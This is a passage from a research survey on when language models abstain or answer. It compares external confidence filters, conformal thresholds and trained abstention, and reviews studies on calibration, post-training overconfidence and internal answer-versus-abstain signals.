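of its answers. The model in the earlier example, which gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, would have to withhold at least a third of its answers to reach 10%, even if its score ranked them perfectly. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Kotte puts this minimum at 38% of questions on TriviaQA and 78% on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. An operator can work it out before building anything, and may conclude that the task needs a better model, not a better threshold.

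### Comparisons with trained abstention

Two studies from October 2026 compare external rules with models trained to abstain. TruthRL's advantage over a filter came only from better answers, so Zhang and colleagues also trained models for accuracy alone, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and left abstention to an external filter. The table compares this approach with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. The figures are error rates among the questions each system answered, averaged over three models and three question sets. Within each row, all systems answer the same share of questions.

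| Trained method | Its own error rate | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on a model with no extra training. Across three settings of TruthRL's abstention reward, the accuracy-trained models averaged 1.5 percentage points fewer errors than TruthRL, but this lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. The external filter therefore roughly matches the best trained method on errors, and its advantage is that the operator can still change the threshold.

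Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe refitted after training remained much more informative, so an operator who updates the model should expect to refit the filter.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares training a model to abstain with making the decision outside it, using a single model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning taught the model to answer or abstain according to a confidence threshold in the prompt. There were four versions of this training, each run with three random seeds. For the external approach, the original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a separate copy was trained to predict which were right. Its predictions were calibrated on another 500 questions. This selector showed an answer only if the predicted chance of its being right was above the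 threshold. A simpler filter used the original model's second-query score, calibrated on the same 500 questions.

The tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not included. Scoring followed Chow's rule, scaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and an error loses t, where t is the threshold. The table gives the average of the results at the two thresholds.

| Test | Method | Answered | Wrong, of those answered | Points per 100 questions |
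|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79% | 43% | −14.1 |
| | Best reinforcement learning version | 28% | 22% | 0.9 |
| | Calibrated second query | 20% | 23% | 2.4 |
| | Learned selector | 31% | 14.5% | 4.2 |
| NQ-Open | Threshold in the prompt, no training | 57% | 74% | −27.9 |
| | Best reinforcement learning version | 10% | 49% | −2.3 |
| | Calibrated second query | 11% | 64% | −3.1 |
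| | Learned selector | 9.5% | 43% | −1.2 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed about 26 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 16 for the simpler filter. Both showed between 4 and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the simpler filter showed only two of 2,000 answers. The selector did better than that filter for all three seeds.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less conclusive. Each run used only 504 questions, and results varied so much between seeds that the study could not establish which version was best. The method also has a weakness: when all eight attempts at a question produce answers, the threshold lowers every reward equally, so it has no effect when the attempts are compared with each other. Longer training on more varied attempts might do better.

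On NQ-Open, every method scored below a program that always abstains. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities, calibrated on TriviaQA, were too high. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it showed were wrong, when no more than 15% should have been. Exact-match grading explains part of the shortfall, since correcting the grades of a reviewed sample raised the selector's score from −1.2 to −0.4.

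### A gate combined with an instruction

An operator can also use both approaches. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is lacking with an external gate. The gate blocks an answer if the average of three scores is below 0.45. The scores are agreement among three answers, agreement after rephrasing the question, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied source text.

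The main test had 50 handmade items, ten in each of five categories, such as questions whose sources contradict each other. The models were already old when the study came out in April 2026. The table shows the share of items on which each model hallucinated.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
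| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither safeguard is enough alone, but combining them did no better than the instruction on two of the three models, and better by only one item on the third, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gate did worst when sources conflicted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, so the gate let 70% of these answers through. The instruction prevented these answers, but it also made both models decline one of the ten questions they could have answered.

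In a second test, with 100 questions and no source text, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62, while the gate blocked at least 98 for every model. Abstaining was correct for all 100, so a program that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. The test still shows that a gate can block answers when a weak model fails to abstain as instructed.

### Costs, transfer and long answers

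The better signals take a lot of computation. Semantic entropy with ten samples means generating eleven answers to show one, and Hintsanen's combination takes about 22 calls to the model per question. That may be acceptable for a medical query but hardly for casual chat. Probes avoid most of this computation, but only operators with access to the model's internals can use them.

A more serious objection is that a threshold chosen on one set of questions often fails on another. Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's ordinary error rate exceeded the target, and the system missed the target in 14 of them. *SCOPE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models that judge which of two responses is better. With a target of 10%, thresholds from an easier test allowed error rates of up to 20% on a harder one. Thresholds from the harder test gave error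 rates of only 3.5–6.7% on the easier one, so the system withheld more judgements than necessary.

A conformal guarantee can fail even without new questions. When Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) moderately changed the mix of question groups in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a standard conformal threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced this to zero on one test, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a case where the questions stay exactly the same. If an operator calibrates a model working alone and then shows it other models' answers, the model's scores change and the guarantee no longer holds.

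A threshold chosen on one dataset sometimes works on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, and found that error rates on a similar test, FactScore, stayed broadly in line with the targets. Even when a threshold doesn't transfer, the signal it is applied to can still be useful. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that one internal signal separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but that the best threshold varied. Resetting it for each dataset improved results by 2.7–23.7%. The practical remedy is therefore to set thresholds using questions from the system's own users, and to reset them as those questions change. Someone has to keep marking answers as right or wrong, which is easy to overlook when a method is described as working "without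 retraining".

Finally, a gate that scores a whole response suits a one-line answer better than a biography. In the answer about Elin Strand, a strict gate would block the three well-supported claims along with the two doubtful dates. Scoring each claim separately solves this but multiplies the computation needed. Farquhar and colleagues scored 150 claims this way, taken from biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. With two questions per claim, the five claims about Elin Strand would need 30 extra answers.

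The system can also make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of removing it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a conformal version of this, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024. The method keeps the most specific version of a claim that meets the guarantee. In "Her first book came out in 1874", for example, "in 1874" might become "in the 1870s", which is more likely to be true than the exact year and more useful than omitting the claim.

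## How well can a model tell what it knows?

All of these approaches need a signal that separates answers a model knows from guesses. Scoring and training can teach a model to act on that signal, and a filter can apply a threshold to it. Language models have such a signal, but it is imperfect, and post-training often weakens it.

### Judging an answer and judging a question

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used two measures to test whether Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers and their ability to answer. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked in a second query whether its own answer is correct, and some external filters use the same score. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated before it writes anything. In the Elin Strand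 example, P(True) would apply to the answer "1902" and P(IK) to the question of when she died.

A model needs training to produce P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then trained the model to predict the label from the question alone, so the ideal prediction for that question was a 67% probability of "I know".

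The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because it chose that option too rarely. P(True) was reasonably calibrated once the model had seen worked examples. Without them, it stayed close to 50% for most answers. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped a lot with short answers but less with code and mathematics.

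After training on trivia, P(IK) worked well on trivia but unevenly on other tasks. The table shows its AUROC for the largest model.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Even where the ranking carried over, the percentages often did not. The version trained on trivia had a Brier score of 0.19 on arithmetic, which improved to 0.04 when the training included arithmetic.

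P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's, so P(IK) may mostly measure general difficulty.

### Results for newer models

More recent results vary with the model, the task and the way of asking. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better and always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.10 and GPT-5 scored 0.12, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then one of Google's newer models, scored 0.37. In every family, larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation. Some of that lead may come from answering more questions correctly, since a model that is usually right can score well just by stating high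 confidence.

A more knowledgeable model is not always better at judging which of its answers are right. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Ministral 3 3B, which was little more than half as accurate. On two of three question sets, the small model's P(True) distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-4.1's did.

Frequent abstention is not good evidence that a model can tell what it knows. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained more than any other model, but its calibration score was only 0.58. Claude 5 Sonnet abstained less and had the best calibration score, 0.86.

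The same model can also judge its own knowledge well on one task and badly on another. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence rose with its accuracy on one set of questions. On twelve simple factual questions, the model stated 100% confidence in eleven answers and 95% in the other, whether or not they were right.

The gap between confidence and success was much larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model put its chance of success at 62% on average and resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, whereas stating 10% for every conjecture would have scored 0.09.

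### How post-training changes confidence

OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration got worse after pretraining, and later work finds the same in other models. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. The table is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

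| Model | Errors made at 95%+ confidence: base | Post-trained | Answers at 95%+ that were wrong: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 10.5% | 4% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 4.9% | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.4% | 12.8% | 3% | 26% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.6% | 4.8% | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.0% | 16.5% | 4% | 23% |

When a model is at least 95% confident, at most 5% of its answers should be wrong. All five base models met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did. Still, at least 83% of the post-trained models' errors came with confidence below 95%, so a filter that rejects answers below that level could catch them.

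Huang and colleagues attribute most of the change to the models' weights, but the chat format also had a large effect in their own test. When they gave three post-trained models the plain prompts used for the base models, confident errors fell by 47% to 83%, and by more than half in two of the three. The models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so the weights clearly matter too.

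One possible cause of overconfidence is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method. It trains the model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The objective rewards widening this gap in probability without limit, so the model can keep improving its training score by becoming surer, even about facts it has never learned. Huang and colleagues tried capping the gap. Compared with ordinary DPO, the cap reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2% after a single pass. The cap seems mainly to prevent damage from training for too long.

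Reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, may add to models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that they often favour confident responses, whether or not those responses are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which post-trained models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This is a problem for P(True), which asks a model to judge whether its own answer is correct.

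Developers can repair much of this damage. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat-trained model looked badly calibrated, but that flattening all its probabilities by the same amount largely fixed this on three tests. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) added a round of fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, using correct answers the model had written. This gave an average calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.88. Developers can also reward accurate percentages, as RLCR does, though *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that the choice of reward can make a model overconfident or underconfident.

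### Familiar names and missing facts

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced part of the signal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and for how features strengthen or suppress one another.

One of their questions asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise. Without the chat format, the model simply continued the sentence with "pickleball". In the chat format, it said that it could not find a record of him. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

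1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features, and the model declines.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features instead. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "basketball".

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed doubt.

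The same pathway can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer.

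On this account, whether the model answers depends partly on whether it recognises the person, when it should depend on whether it knows the fact. A model trained on many texts about Elin Strand's botany but none about her death might therefore be more likely to invent a date than one trained on nothing about her.

The evidence comes from a few prompts and one fairly old model, and some tests did not go as expected. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The other changes had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. But other researchers found similar signals for known and unknown names in a base model, and showed that these also affect refusals after chat training. Post-training therefore seems to build on a signal that pretraining created.

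### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer or whose supplied text lacks the necessary information.

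Before a model writes its first token, it scores every token it could write. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The sign of this margin, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models often answered when they should have abstained.

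Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward layer, the main building blocks of these models. They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed. Components whose gates stayed open when pushed towards closed promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed when pushed towards open promote abstaining. The two groups together made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

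They then changed the components' strength:

- Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut wrongly answered questions from 30% of the unanswerable ones to 20%. But it raised wrongly declined questions from 32% of the answerable ones to 42%.
- Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect. Wrongly declined questions fell to 21% and wrongly answered ones rose to 42%.
- Removing the abstention components made models answer more often but hardly affected the margin's AUROC.
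- Removing the answering components also made models answer more often, which is surprising, and it lowered the AUROC by 0.17. These components evidently help a model to tell the two kinds of question apart, and do not simply push it to answer.

Amplifying either group thus traded one kind of mistake for the other, much as moving a threshold would. A small network that took the components' individual contributions as input did better, raising the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cutting wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not fully use when deciding whether to answer.

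These results partly support the Anthropic account, since both describe competing internal signals for answering and abstaining. They differ on which comes first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining was the default and familiarity suppressed it, whereas in the ten open models the signal for answering built up first and the signal for abstaining appeared late. The two studies used different models and questions, so both descriptions could be right. Nguyen and colleagues did not test wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday, where the form of the question gives no clue.

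### Errors that look like knowledge

Some errors show few signs of uncertainty. *Too Consistent to Detect* calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 further samples. The table shows how well four signals distinguished right answers from these errors and from less consistent ones. The ranges cover four models and two question sets.

| Signal | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on other errors |
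|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy, which relies on agreement between sampled answers, did worst overall. The probe kept a good part of its accuracy on self-consistent errors, so even these can leave some trace inside the model. Using a second model improves detection further, because models tend to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. When *Too Consistent to Detect* combined the original probe with one that read another model's internal state, AUROC on these errors rose to 0.81–0.93.

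Misconceptions in the training text are one plausible cause of confident errors, though nobody has yet isolated their effect. Facts that changed after training are another cause. If a model's training text ends before a minister leaves office, nothing in it contradicts the old name, and every internal signal may indicate near certainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) lists such cut-offs among the causes of errors that no rewording corrects. The model can sometimes infer that an answer may be out of date, since ministers change, unlike birthdays, but only from the question and today's date.

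Models can also be sure of a wrong answer even when they have learned the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the prompt. Even harmless changes caused errors on 4–14% of these questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be truthful and accurate. Between 9% and 43% of such errors were made with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that filters based on certainty miss many of these high-certainty errors, whichever measure and threshold they use.

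The share of errors made with high confidence varies widely. In Huang and colleagues' post-trained models, it was 5–16% at a 95% confidence threshold. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts contained hallucinations, and most made 10–30% of their errors with at least 90% confidence. For OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, the figure was 69%. However, that model gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of all its judgements, and the other 12% contained 31% of its errors. Judgements below 90% confidence were therefore about three times as likely to be wrong as the rest. Flagging them would help, but would miss most of the model's errors.

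### Absent doubt and unused doubt

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring how often a model has some sign that it doesn't know an answer. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again in ten rewordings that added no hints, using several instructions and sampling settings. In a second version of the test, one instruction invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

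| Result across all versions of a question | Without the invitation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but expressed doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Always wrong and never in doubt | 36% | 4% |

When not invited to express doubt, the models answered 36% of these questions wrongly every time and never expressed doubt. Inviting doubt reduced this share to 4%, so in most of these cases the models could express doubt but did so only when invited.

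This probably overstates how well the models recognise what they don't know, because one expression of doubt among many attempts was enough to count. The first row is just as lenient. In a typical case, only 13–17% of the rewordings produced the right answer, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. A model that so rarely gets a fact right should have been unsure of it.

Nguyen and colleagues give a more cautious estimate. Their models made the wrong decision about 31 times in 100, and directly reading the models' internal components corrected 12 of those. On that evidence, about 40% of the wrong decisions came from failing to use information the model had. In the other 60%, either the models lacked the information or the method could not detect it.

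The unused share is probably smaller for facts that a model has never learned, since the form of the question does not help. It is smaller still for confident errors. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with five remedies that needed no retraining, including repeated sampling and a prompt that asked for caution. None removed more than about 8% of the errors made with at least 95% confidence, and the model also lost a third of its correct answers under the cautious prompt.

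## Do models act on their own confidence?

A model may have a useful estimate of whether it is right and still answer when that estimate is low. To abstain well, it has to use the estimate to decide whether to answer. If a prompt sets a confidence threshold, the model also has to become more cautious as the threshold rises. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that models use their estimates to some extent but often fail to become more cautious when the threshold rises.

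### Confidence influences abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to answer. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain, and falsely warned that some might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain.

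To test whether confidence causes the decision to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 questions where it did so only weakly. While the model processed 500 other questions, they added this difference to its activity to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the largest subtraction and on 7.0% with the largest addition.

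This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision to answer or abstain. But the 50 questions were chosen partly by how probable the abstention option was, so the difference may also encode a readiness to abstain. The signal was also a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. As Gemma went from answering 34% of the questions to 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59% to 54%.

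### What following a threshold requires

An open rubric asks for more than this, because the model has to adjust its caution to a stated number. Moon breaks this down into three requirements:

1. Abstaining must be an available reply.
2. The model must apply the threshold to its probability of being correct.
3. It must have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), one from each of three post-training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Half of the 1,000 short questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold, and gave partial credit equal to that threshold for abstaining.

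Moon also added a line to 500 of the questions that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line offering the option to abstain raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention when the line was present (−0.8 percentage points) and slightly reduced it when the line was absent (−5.5 points). A tester who looked only at the 91% might miss that the models were mostly responding to the offer rather than following the threshold rule.

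Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold number did. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it had more room in four other open models. They abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line present, and raising the threshold still added at most 3.4 points.

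The decisions on individual questions were often inconsistent too. Without the extra line, the checkpoints answered some questions that they had declined at a lower threshold, which no model with fixed beliefs would do under Chow's rule. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst checkpoint. (Moon's test cannot rule out that the stated threshold changed the models' beliefs.)

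With the line, such reversals were rare. The models behaved as if they had less than an even chance of being right on nearly every question. This had some justification for the final version of OLMo 3, which would have correctly answered only 32% of the questions it declined. But it also withheld many answers that it could have identified as likely to be correct.

### Telling the model its chance of being right

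Models might ignore the threshold because they have no good estimate to compare with it. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. On 50 questions, the prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

If the stated probability is between 60% and 85%, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. If it is 20%, 40% or 95%, the choice should be the same at both thresholds. Moon measured how much more the threshold changed the model's choices in the first case than in the second. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

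Some models may have discounted the stated probability. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own P(True) for the answer about as heavily as the stated probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability but still barely applied the threshold.

When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints' scores rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. These models can evidently make the comparison to some degree, but they hardly do so when a real question is present. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question present. Yet when they judged their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

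### Enforcing the threshold from outside

Moon also made the models answer every question, then used software to show only the answers whose P(True) was above the threshold. P(True) was first recalibrated using the correct answers to the same 500 questions. The table compares this with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. As in the Qwen3-14B comparison, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

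| Threshold | Who decides | Answered | Right, of those answered | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Model | 7% | 82% | 2.5 |
| | Software | 46% | 71% | 9.2 |
| 75% | Model | 9% | 84% | 0.8 |
| | Software | 17% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 90% | Model | 8% | 81% | −0.5 |
| | Software | 4% | 89% | 0.1 |

The software did clearly better only at 50%. At 75% the difference could be due to chance, and at 90% neither method did noticeably better or worse than saying nothing.

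The models chose well which questions to answer. They were right on more than 80% of those they answered, compared with 47% of all 500 when they had to answer every one. Moon found no clear advantage in using P(True) to pick the same number of questions instead. But the models answered about 8% of the questions whatever the threshold, even though a threshold of 50% justified answering nearly half.

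The software's lead also depended on the questions used to calibrate it. When calibrated on TriviaQA, it answered 29% of PopQA questions at a threshold of 75% and scored about 7 points per 100 questions below the models' own decisions. When calibrated on PopQA, it was cautious on TriviaQA and beat the models by about 10 points at a threshold of 50%.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon next fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, with thresholds of 50% and 90% in the prompts. The training examples gave an answer only when the model's recalibrated P(True) was above the stated threshold. If the model had learned the rule, it should also have applied it to thresholds not used in training.

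| Stated threshold | In the training? | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 17% |
| 50% | Yes | 31% |
| 60% | No | 4% |
| 75% | No | 1% |
| 90% | Yes | 0% |

The model answered fewer questions at a 30% confidence threshold than at 50%, though a lower threshold should have led it to answer more. The behaviour it had learned was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to over 93%.

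Training with four thresholds instead of two worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and its decisions almost never reversed as the threshold rose. But it failed a test Moon had set beforehand, which required its decisions to match the software's at a new threshold better than at a neighbouring training threshold. The request for a short reply again made it answer 93% of the questions. Moon trained this version only once, and the extra thresholds also added training examples.

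Models may be able to learn to follow a stated threshold. The two-threshold training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from −5 to 9 points per 100 questions at a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training and carried a penalty of 3 for each error. For now, though, training a separate model for each penalty seems to work better. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained for a single penalty outperformed a model trained to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt stated.

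Moon's models were all small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study did abstain more as the threshold rose, though not enough. On similar questions, the final versions of Moon's four main models abstained no more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%.

### Stated stakes in larger models

Some tests of large models find even less response. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the penalty for an error, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models' stated confidence in their answers and how often they abstained both changed little with the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* likewise describes the frontier models it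 tested as "effectively penalty-blind".

Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if software had applied Chow's rule to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the models' own decisions lost an average of 73 points per 100 questions, on the same scale as Moon's software comparison. The rule would have cut the loss to 19 points.

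Wang and colleagues conclude that models' confidence often indicates that they may be wrong, but that the models fail to act on it. The figures support only part of this conclusion. With penalties this high, answering is worthwhile only at 91% confidence or more, so almost any rule that made the models abstain more would have reduced their losses. Even with Chow's rule, all ten models would have done worse than a program that never answered, because their stated confidence was off by between 47 and 85 percentage points on average. On this exam, their confidence estimates were poor, as were their decisions about when to answer. The prompt may also have encouraged them to answer, since it asked for their "best answer" right after explaining the scoring.

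GPT-5 mini does respond to a larger reward for abstaining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told it how many points it would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, then made it answer the questions it had declined. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 had no real effect on the share of wrong answers it withheld (48% before and 47% after). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%. It also increased the share of right answers withheld, from 10% to 32%.

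The model could have earned more points in both cases. With a penalty of 100, it should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, it should always have abstained.

The full I-CALM prompt combines such payoffs with a request for a confidence score and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it with a filter on stated confidence that let through the same number of answers. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers it withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld, and report that the prompt improved on the filter by an average of 28.7% across three models. The improvement was 78% for Llama 3 8B and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but for GPT-5 mini the prompt did 8% worse than the filter. Like Moon's models, Llama was sensitive to wording. It answered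 only 0.2% of the questions when the prompt simply told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, found that stating a confidence threshold does change how often large models abstain. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 100%, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

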